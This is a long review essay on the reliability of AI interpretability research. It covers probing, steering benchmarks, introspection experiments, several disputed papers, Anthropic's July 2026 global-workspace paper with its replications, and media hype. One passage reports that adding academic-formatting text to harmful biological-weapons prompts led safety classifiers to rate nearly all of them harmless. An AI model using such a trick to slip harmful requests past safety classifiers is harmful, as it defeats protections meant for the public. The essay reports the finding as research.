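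A member of the DeepMind side replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and known flaws, and that a useful method shouldn't need such a long search for a good use. Marks accepted much of this evidence but thought some of it counted against interpretability in general. He also described a better use for features: removing an unwanted influence from a classifier when no labelled examples of that influence are available. His own demonstration had removed the effect of gender from a classifier that predicts people's occupations. Others later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks agreed that this made him less confident his approach would succeed on harder problems.

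Marks's objection is convincing about what the probing experiments show in principle. But it doesn't help someone who wants to detect harmful requests now, because the ordinary probe is more accurate and takes less compute.

Changing a model's behaviour, known as steering, is a different task from detection. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, they tried to make the model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$:

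$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method gets no credit if the model's output is only about the Golden Gate Bridge and doesn't address the question.

One of the simplest competitors is difference-in-means. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction.

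| Method | Detection (AUC, chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the benchmark authors' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
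| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the poor detection score comes from the features' automatic descriptions. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words worked about as well, though it may be unusually effective here because a language model wrote the test passages. Using labelled examples to choose features didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues say the result at least partly reflects the limits of automatic labelling, and they also had an interest in promoting their own method.

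Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal. They selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and steering with those features performed nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. This suggests that good features for steering existed but the earlier test used the wrong ones. However, LoRA had scored well below simple prompting in the original comparison, and a supervised method gives up one of the main attractions of autoencoders, which is that nobody has to specify the concepts in advance.

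Features still seem useful for exploration. In the biological-weapons note, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noticed that their classifier had wrongly learned to treat a feature for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. When they added text that activated this feature to harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated nearly all of the prompts harmless. Text chosen by inspecting the raw activations was much less effective. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to find accidental patterns, but they could find the same ones with an ordinary probe once they thought to look. So features can help researchers notice problems, though perhaps only ones that other methods could also reveal.

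### Reports of introspection

In October 2025 Lindsey reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude models could sometimes notice a change to their own internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is the preprint version. The experiment uses concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activity as it runs. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" and ask whether it detects one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

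A model could pass this test without introspecting in any interesting sense. If researchers inject the concept "ocean", the model may start writing about the sea, read its own words and infer that something is wrong. Lindsey answered that Claude reported the injection immediately, before it had written anything that would reveal the concept. He also warned that, apart from detecting and naming the concept, what the model said about its experience might be made up.

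Injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The trials without injection don't rule this out, because a model that says "no" without an injection could still say "yes" to anything after one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) therefore asked injected models other questions, including some to which the answer is plainly no, whether a different model had received an injection, and whether the model had acquired various new experiences. The study used 821 concepts, far more than a few published transcripts could cover, and recorded detection separately from correct naming. It concluded that models can detect that something has happened without reliably identifying what it was.

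Other work supports the basic effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a 2025 replication on an open-weight Qwen model, and another experiment in which a model detected injections more often than chance on a task that didn't call for a yes or no. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs of detection in three open models, with all the code and samples available. These models usually denied that anything had happened, but the injection shifted the probabilities they gave to possible answers, which wasn't visible from the answers alone.

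It is less clear whether "introspection" is the right word. *Latent Introspection* also describes a study in which models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to the text they were reading. They may detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddness is internal. Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises an experiment in which a model learned to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of concepts it hadn't met in training. This shows that models can learn the skill, but it is weaker evidence about what they do without such training.

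The claim that models sometimes detect an injected concept has held up well, but the stronger suggestion that they can identify the concept has held up less well, at least in open models. Outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude, so they can't check whether it differs.

### Three disputes over peer-reviewed papers

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues presented a fact-editing method called ROME at NeurIPS, in the paper that Nanda credited with activation patching. They gave a model prompts about well-known facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and added noise to the name so that the model no longer answered correctly. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time. The model answered correctly again when they restored certain middle layers, which suggested that the fact was stored there. After they rewrote weights in one of these layers, the model placed the tower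 in Rome, and this seemed to confirm that they had found the right place.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best where the tracing signal is strongest, as it should if the fact is stored there. For one layer of the open model GPT-J, they found a correlation of about −0.13 between the strength of the signal and the success of the edit. For many facts, tracing pointed to quite different layers from the ones usually edited, but editing the usual layers still worked. The choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did, though tracing helped a little in one variant of the editing task.

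ROME remains a way to edit facts, and tracing may still show where information passes through the network. But a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues list many other studies that had also used editing to validate a location. The Dallas experiment on Claude has a similar limit, since it didn't show that the Texas features are the only or best place to change the answer.

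The second peer-reviewed claim, about how small networks learn group operations, came from Bilal Chughtai and colleagues at ICML in 2023. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to predict the result of one rearrangement followed by another. They concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. To score a possible answer $c$, a network would in effect compute

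$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed similar networks and found a different method. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into families called cosets. One family might contain every rearrangement that moves the third card to position one. If the first rearrangement does this, and the second moves the card in position one to position four, together they move the third card to position four. A few facts like this are enough to identify the combined rearrangement.

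Both explanations could fit much of the same evidence, because a neuron that tracks one of these families will also show a strong pattern in the corresponding matrices. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, a 2024 paper by a third team, partly reconciled them. The team turned its own, more complete explanation into mathematical proofs about the networks' accuracy. For 45% of the networks it trained on five-card rearrangements, it could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95%. It couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Both had left out something important, even though the network they described was small enough to train on one processor. Lan and colleagues probably had this case in mind when they described two reviewed papers with contradictory explanations.

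The last dispute concerns a narrower form of activation patching, in which researchers copy only the value along one direction to test whether that direction represents something. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the output can change for the wrong reason. A network with three neurons is enough to see how. Suppose that for an input $x$ the neurons and the output are

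$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. The test uses the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. Copying its value from the input 5 to the input 3 adds 1 to each of those neurons, so $h$ becomes $(4, 1, 3)$ and the output becomes $2 + 3 = 5$. The copied value came from a neuron that doesn't affect the output and took effect through one that is normally zero, but the result makes the direction appear to carry the input.

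Makelov and colleagues didn't reject the test, but they asked for more evidence that the network really uses the direction. Two months later, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose methods the paper had criticised, published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept, and they blamed the practical examples on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They also credited the paper with advancing the field. The three-neuron example is simple arithmetic and isn't in doubt, but how often the problem affects real studies remains open.

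### What the comparison can and can't show

The table counts months from the first public version of each claim, including preprints, to the first main challenge.

| Claim | Published | Months | Challenge published | Code and weights behind the original | Original page amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads drive in-context learning | Anthropic's site, 2022 | 35 | ICML 2025 | Weights closed, but the definition works on open models | A definition in September 2022; the main claim still stood in July 2026 |
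| Autoencoder features are practical tools | Anthropic's site, from 2023 | 15 | ICML 2025 and a forum post | Weights closed | No correction notice on the classifier note in January 2026 |
| Models can introspect | Anthropic's site, 2025 | 5 | Preprints | Weights closed | Unknown |
| Editing confirms where facts are stored | NeurIPS 2022 | 11 | NeurIPS 2023 | Both public | Unknown |
| Networks multiply groups with matrices | ICML 2023 | 10 | ICML 2024 | Code public, networks small enough to retrain | Unknown |
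| Copying along a direction can mislead | ICLR 2024 | 2 | Preprint | Both public | Unknown |

This section includes these six cases because someone challenged them, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for either kind of publication. That would require a random sample of claims from each kind and equally thorough attempts to test them all. Famous claims also attract more critics, and Anthropic's are among the most famous in the field.

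The delays are hard to compare for similar reasons. The self-published claims went unchallenged for longer on average, but most of the difference comes from the induction-head claim, and researchers could not make the decisive comparison until they discovered function vector heads in 2023. Closed weights were less of an obstacle here than for the introspection claim. Olsson and colleagues had made a claim about language models in general, so Yin and Steinhardt could test it on open ones, while the original introspection claim is about particular Claude models.

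The mistakes look similar in the two groups. In several cases, researchers ran an experiment that worked but concluded more than it could support, because they hadn't compared it with a simpler method or a rival explanation. The ROME paper's reviewers accepted an inference that Hase and colleagues later undermined, and there's no obvious reason to think reviewers would have caught the confusion over in-context learning. Conferences later helped by giving critics of self-published work a reviewed venue for their challenges, but the critics' preprints were public months before the conference.

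Some of the critics were also insiders. Nanda co-wrote the induction-head paper and the matrix account of groups, but also the probing study, DeepMind's negative results and the paper on misleading directions. Yin and Steinhardt thank him for feedback on their study, which challenged his earlier work. In such a small field, researchers' willingness to criticise their own side may matter as much as formal review.

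### Corrections on pages that authors can edit

Researchers can correct a web article at any time and put the correction where every reader will see it, but they can also change the text without telling anyone. A preprint server keeps each dated version, and a conference paper normally stays the same after publication, so readers can usually tell which text a critic was answering. Readers of a web article depend on its authors to keep a record of changes.

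Olsson and colleagues kept a change log at the end of their article. An entry from 20 September 2022, six months after publication, records a correction to the definition of an induction head. The entry is valuable partly because it lets readers check the change, which seems to have made the wording worse. In the corrected version, the head attends to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one. But in the sequence A, B, A, the head at the second A attends to B because B came after the first A. The next sentence of the definition gives the right meaning, so few readers will have been misled, but without the log hardly anyone would know that the wording had changed.

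A log of this kind records the changes authors make, and authors seldom change an article because someone else has published a better explanation. In July 2026, more than a year after Yin and Steinhardt's study, the article still presented its original hypothesis about large models. Leaving it unchanged isn't misconduct, since the hypothesis was hedged from the start and an article records what its authors thought at the time. Conference papers don't usually gain a warning in this situation either. Similarly, nobody has shown that the numbers in the note on biological-weapons classifiers are wrong, so there may be nothing to correct, but a reader who finds the note through a search won't learn from it that a test on 113 datasets found no general advantage.

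Forum authors often correct themselves in a new post. Some of the researchers behind the probing study had earlier posted more encouraging results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said their results were "now substantially more negative" and connected the change to their new paper. Regular forum readers would have seen this at once, but anyone who finds the earlier post later will see it only if someone has added a link there.

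Comments can show readers how a finding was challenged. Those under DeepMind's post include Marks's objection and the replies to it, a correction to a figure caption, and a criticism that its writer withdrew after noticing that the post had already addressed it. The forum's moderators also promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results, which many journals are reluctant to publish. Anthropic's site has no open comments. The two comments on its induction-head article came from researchers the authors had invited, and both supported the paper. Distill's editors, by contrast, could show an unanswered objection in an article's margin.

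## The global workspace paper of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic used its own research site to publish a long interactive article about Claude's inner workings, along with code, a web tool and three signed commentaries by outside experts. The release is a good test of what a wealthy laboratory can offer in place of journal review. It also shows how much outsiders can check when they have the method but no access to the model.

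*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes its main idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that mostly work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, where the other systems can use it. Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude has something similar. A small set of internal patterns holds the concepts that the model can report, call up on request and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

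### How the Jacobian lens works

At each token, a language model keeps a running total, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The total after the last layer determines the next word. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words the total at an earlier layer makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on.

Suppose researchers nudge the total slightly at a middle layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final totals for that token and later ones, which makes some words more likely. The effect depends on the text. A certain nudge might raise the score for "spider" by 0.5 in an article about gardens, by 0.1 in a recipe and not at all in a contract, for an average of 0.2. The average is a better guide to what the nudge generally means than any one text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over token positions and 1,000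 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the total at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or any later one. This gives one table of numbers per layer. To read the model's state, researchers multiply the total by that layer's table and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, applies the last step directly, as if the later layers changed nothing.

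The method also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

In the best-known example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the J-lens at the middle layers. To test whether this was a by-product, the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the running total and changed nothing else. Claude then answered "6".

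The same kind of swap produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude used the step before it had worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changes the answer without any reasoning, which might happen if the "spider" direction already contained some of the "8" direction.

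A better test used a representation of the hidden step that the researchers had built without the J-lens. They split it into a part inside the J-space, which usually accounted for 10–15% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from indirectly changing the J-space.

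Some of the other examples show better results than the paper's averages. Swapping "France" for "China" made Claude give China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps of this kind succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 53%. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-lens.

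The researchers also found tasks that don't depend on the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions. This selectivity is central to the comparison with a workspace, because directions that influenced everything equally would not separate deliberate from automatic processing.

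### What Anthropic released

Readers of the article can use the viewer the team used in its research. It shows a table of the top word at each layer and token, and readers can pick a word and follow its rank through the model. The companion post, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explains the findings without the mathematics and links to the other materials. The code repository contains the prompts from the experiments and a working version of the lens. Neuronpedia built a tool that applies the lens to open-weight models. It added ten more models in the first week and now offers ready-made lenses for 36, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Neuronpedia warns that swaps are easy to overdo on smaller models.

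This is much more help than replicators had with the 2025 poetry experiment, when they had to infer the settings from charts. The lens also takes far less compute than training millions of features. But only Anthropic can repeat the spider experiment on Claude itself.

### Commentary that changed the paper

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects the outside reviews. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues study whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

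In late May and early June, Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project. The paper was still changing, partly because of their questions. They marked the passages that discuss findings made after the commentary's first draft, so readers can see some of what the exchange produced.

The neuroscientists' main objection to the draft concerned "ignition". When a faint image becomes strong enough for a person to notice, brain activity jumps suddenly instead of rising smoothly. In global workspace theory, this jump is a mark of conscious access. The draft didn't show anything similar in Claude. The neuroscientists suggested showing a model images of varying contrast, and the published paper includes a text version of this test. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filled the gap with a blend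 of the model's internal codes for two countries, and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought the J-space held too much. It can contain about 25 active directions, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. In a further analysis, many of the corresponding words belonged together, and the whole set amounted to about six coherent ideas. In another new test, holding a concept in mind made Claude moderately worse at arithmetic, as expected if the two tasks compete for space.

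They also suggested borrowing experiments that psychologists use to separate conscious control from habit. In one, Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name a different country. When the researchers removed the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace, Claude wrongly named France about five times as often, though it could still name France when asked. In another experiment, based on a suggestion from Lindsey, the first word of a sequence determined the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space hurt performance when other words separated those two words, but not when they were adjacent.

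Good journal reviewers ask for experiments like these, and these ones improved the paper. But they mainly tested how closely Claude matches the reviewers' theory, and both men have an obvious interest in the theory's success. They call the work "a landmark in consciousness research", though they list ignition among the things not yet fully demonstrated. Dehaene discloses that he used Claude to help with the first draft of the commentary.

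Butlin and colleagues pressed harder on what the evidence establishes. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

- Some of Claude's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including separate specialist modules that all receive its contents.

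They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. The third goes beyond what the paper shows, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves report finding no clearly separate modules. Butlin and colleagues accept the term "global workspace" but expect many readers to think it means a single mechanism. They also point out that the J-lens picks out directions that affect later words, so it would tend to find widely influential ones even if each worked in a different way.

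### Nanda's replication

Nanda split the paper into four claims. The scientific claim is that a model has a "cognitive space" where it stores the intermediate steps of a computation. The methodological claim is that the J-lens gives better access to that space than the logit lens does. The practical claim is that the lens is useful, for example in investigating why a model misbehaved. The philosophical claim is that the space resembles a global workspace. He found the first two persuasive and the third somewhat persuasive. He called the fourth the least interesting and didn't feel qualified to judge it.

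He had also tested the work with two trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Anthropic gave him an advance draft, and the three built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They averaged over 25 short prompts instead of 1,000, which should matter little because ten were almost as good in the paper's tests.

| Test on Qwen | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect | |
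| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success | |
| Division of the layers into blocks | Similar blocks, but less clean | Four or five overlapping bands instead of three |
| Multilingual prompts | Succeeded, for both reading and swapping | New test data |
| Typos | Succeeded | New test data |
| Word association | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success | The test accepted only one answer, but related words ranked high |
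| Multi-step factual recall | Weak effect | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step |
| Rhyme planning | Failed | Possibly experimenter error or a weaker model |
| Arithmetic | Failed | Possibly experimenter error or a weaker model |

The result for factual recall is hard to interpret because a model may represent "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping "France" for "China" would then push the answer towards "Beijing" even if the model never identified France as a separate step. The timing of the swaps is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but the explanation could account for the whole effect in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require real intermediate steps.

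He writes that he replicated the core claims, but the results in the table are less favourable. He had been most impressed that researchers could change the hidden steps of Claude's computations, including in poetry and arithmetic, but the tests of this failed or were inconclusive on Qwen. His replication is good evidence that the lens can read meaningful concepts from another company's model, but weak evidence that this model uses them to reason. The failure on rhymes is also consistent with outsiders' earlier difficulty finding rhyme planning in open models.

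The group also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The result is preliminary and the sample completions are hand-picked. Still, reviewers rarely extend a method before its publication. This reviewer could do so because the method needed little compute and worked on a model whose weights he could access. The group computed a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight Nvidia H200 processors.

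### Other attempts to repeat the work

*JLence*, a GitHub project, reports a replication run on a single Mac. Its developer worked from someone else's write-up instead of Anthropic's code, and tested four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. The developer counts five of six headline findings as replicated. In the largest model, on a question that requires knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in France, "Paris" reached first place in the J-lens ranking six layers before it did in the logit lens ranking. One of the five replicated findings comes from comparing what a model says about its desires with the words in its J-space, and the developer calls those results anecdotal.

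The selectivity finding failed. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the language, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. In the largest model, removing the main J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, and removing an equal number of random directions reduced it by 31.8%. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed answers about Germany in the smallest and largest models where the developer checked, so the edit was closer to "European country" than to "France".

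The developer attributes the failure to the models' size and to a simpler way of removing the J-space. Either explanation might be right, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a workspace. But without selectivity, the rest of the evidence shows only that some readable directions have a strong influence, which is much less surprising.

The clearest negative result comes from GPT-2, an old and very small language model. A self-described beginner used 60 test prompts to compare how well the J-lens and the logit lens predicted the word the model would choose next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smallest version. On a version with 355 million parameters, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. Computing the lens from five times as much text made no real difference on the smallest version.

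This test has limits. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens is also not mainly meant to predict the next word, and even in Claude its top words seldom match the next word until the last few layers. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five places ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The result is weak evidence about Claude, but it is a reason not to assume the lens works on every language model.

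Another outsider tested whether one of Neuronpedia's ready-made lenses could detect when a small Qwen model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies, but the difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. Nanda had predicted roughly this result, as he expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them.

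### Hoel's objections

The most critical response came from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who published *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel mainly argues that the method assumes what it should test. The J-lens by definition measures how strongly an internal state affects what the model will say, so the researchers were bound to find that J-space contents are reportable. If a theory also defines consciousness as availability for report, no experiment could separate consciousness from reportability, and the theory becomes unfalsifiable. Hoel also notes that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, captures much of the same structure.

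He thinks most of the other findings have equally deflating explanations. Ignition might just be the model settling on one meaning of an ambiguous word, which it has to do eventually. Broadcasting might only reflect that information that strongly affects the output tends to be used by later layers.

The circularity objection is strong against the verbal report experiments, where Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the definition of the lens leads one to expect some relationship. It is weaker against the spider experiment. The lens selects the "spider" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "spider", but this doesn't imply that replacing that direction with the one for "ant" will change "8" to "6", or that Claude will keep writing in Spanish after a swap that makes it call the passage French. Those results could have come out differently, as the second did on the small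 models in *JLence*.

Hoel also attacks the division of the model into three zones. In the paper's diagram of Sonnet 4.5, the layers form three groups with similar J-lens directions within each group. The first group covers a third of the layers, the second is a long middle section, and the third is a short final one. The researchers call these zones sensory, workspace and motor. They admit that some other models have more gradual transitions and sometimes extra blocks, and that the diagram makes the transitions look sharper than they are because it samples only some of the layers. They also describe their boundary between workspace and motor layers as "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel considers this a serious admission because that boundary separates the workspace from plain output.

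Nanda points to an analysis by someone at the company Prime Intellect, apparently using Anthropic's code, in which open models show no sharp division into three bands. He stresses that the analysis isn't his and isn't an exact replication. But he also found messier bands in Qwen himself, and he was unconvinced by some of the paper's finer claims about structure. The three-part division is therefore one of the least secure parts of the paper, at least as a description of language models in general.

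His complaint about missing details is partly fair. Anthropic released the code and prompts, but it hasn't published Claude's architecture, and the paper gives layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth. Outsiders can't tell whether the sharp blocks in Sonnet 4.5 come from something unusual about how Anthropic built it.

Hoel also objects to the paper's presentation and publicity. He describes beautiful figures, a huge social media campaign and a paper so long that no critic could address all of it promptly, and writes that "the difference between press releases and research is getting thinner and thinner." He has a stake in the argument, since he is starting a venture to develop better theories of consciousness and promotes it in the post.

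Nanda separates the paper's scientific claims from its philosophical ones, which removes much of the disagreement. Claude could store intermediate steps in a readable form whether or not this resembles anything in a brain. Hoel himself calls the paper interesting on how reportable information may help with multi-step reasoning. His best arguments are against treating it as evidence about consciousness, but the researchers had already limited their claim to "access consciousness", meaning that information is available for report and reasoning. They leave open whether any experience goes with it.

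### How this compares with journal review

At a journal, an editor chooses the reviewers, usually without telling the authors who they are. Anthropic chose the commentators on this paper itself. They weren't all admirers, and Anthropic published their doubts in full. But two of them had developed the theory that inspired the work, Nanda had co-written the interpretability team's first long paper, and none of the commentators thought the whole approach was mistaken. The acknowledgments list 23 people who gave feedback on earlier versions, including Michael Graziano, who developed a rival theory of consciousness. Only seven of the 23 wrote commentaries, so readers don't know what the other 16 thought.

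The commentators saw drafts before release, and some could ask for new analyses. This gave them more influence than most conference reviewers, who typically read a finished submission and one reply. Nanda also ran experiments, which few reviewers have time for, but none of the commentators reports running one on Claude. When Dehaene and Naccache wanted a new test, Anthropic's researchers ran it and told them the results.

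The commentators could decline to take part or write something damning, but they could not reject the paper, because Anthropic decided what to publish and when. A journal editor who agreed with Butlin and colleagues might have insisted on a more cautious title, since the evidence for a unified workspace is incomplete and comes mostly from Claude models. The editor might also have delayed publication until the researchers had tested the layer structure on several open models. Anthropic could have given these powers to an acting editor, as Distill did, and kept the web format.

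Still, readers learn more from these commentaries than from most journal reviews, which often stay private. They can see who reviewed the paper, which arguments convinced the reviewers and which experiments failed on Qwen, but not the first draft or the full exchange of comments. They have to open a separate document to find the failed experiments, since the companion post mentions only that Nanda replicated "some of" the findings.

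The process was fast, taking about five or six weeks from the first exchanges with Dehaene and Naccache to publication, whereas NeurIPS took about four months to reach a decision in 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No Space Like J-Space* was online by 9 July, three days after the release, and Hoel's post by 14 July. *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives readers a small example to follow on an open model. But the early critics had to respond before anyone had done a large independent study, and the later tests reached far fewer people than the announcement.

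Anthropic was still working on this kind of tool in October, when it published a short note in *Circuits Updates* on an improved readout method.

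## How claims change between paper, company post and news

Most people who hear about an interpretability finding probably get it from a company's post or a news story, and a claim can grow stronger each time someone retells it. Critics call this hype, but they use the word for anything from enthusiasm to dishonesty. It is easier to apply a narrower definition, in which hype is a claim stronger than the evidence for it, because anyone can check for that by comparing the paper, the post and the news story.

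Research on health news suggests that peer review doesn't prevent hype. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and with 668 news stories.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
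|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Reviewers had approved the papers, but they don't normally see the press releases. The figures don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since everyone may be tempted to overstate some findings. There was also little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

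Interpretability is only loosely comparable to health research. Health researchers broadly agree on how a correlation differs from a cause, but nobody has a standard for how much evidence justifies using a word like "planning". Anthropic's papers also describe the product it sells, and no journal had reviewed them, so a post could match its paper and still exaggerate. No one seems to have done a similar study of interpretability coverage. The two releases compared here are among the field's best known, so comparing them can show how claims change but not how often.

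### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, the titles describing one Anthropic study became bolder from paper to company post to news article. Templeton and colleagues subtitled their paper *Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. Anthropic called its companion post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. Three days later, Axios published *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), though in the article it wrote only that they had mapped "portions" of the model's mind.

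Anthropic opened the post by saying it had identified how Claude represents millions of concepts. The researchers had extracted millions of features, but features aren't the same as concepts. One San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary split into eleven narrower ones in the largest. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team had scored only 100 random features for interpretability. The evidence supports the claim that many features track recognisable concepts, but not the claim that millions do.

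The post does include the main limitations near the end. Anthropic wrote that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts and that finding the rest with current methods would cost too much. It added that researchers still had to learn how the model uses its features and show that those features could be used to improve safety. Anthropic left out other doubts, including Templeton and colleagues' warning that an autoencoder's training goal is only a proxy for interpretability and that improving it might not get at what they care about. Anthropic also praised Claude's "best-in-industry safety profile" in the post, though the experiments hadn't tested it.

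Later that week, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours to talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In the announcement, Anthropic called the alteration "a precise, surgical change" and said it had not used hidden instructions or extra training.

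The change was precise in that it targeted one feature, but it made the model bring up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. In the paper's version of the experiment, the researchers had set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a detail missing from the announcement. The demonstration made a real causal effect vivid, but users couldn't tell from a conversation whether Anthropic had altered a feature or simply told the model to keep mentioning the bridge, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account. They also couldn't judge whether features were a good way to control a model. Templeton and colleagues had not rigorously compared them with other methods, and in Wu and colleagues' later benchmark, ordinary prompts worked much better.

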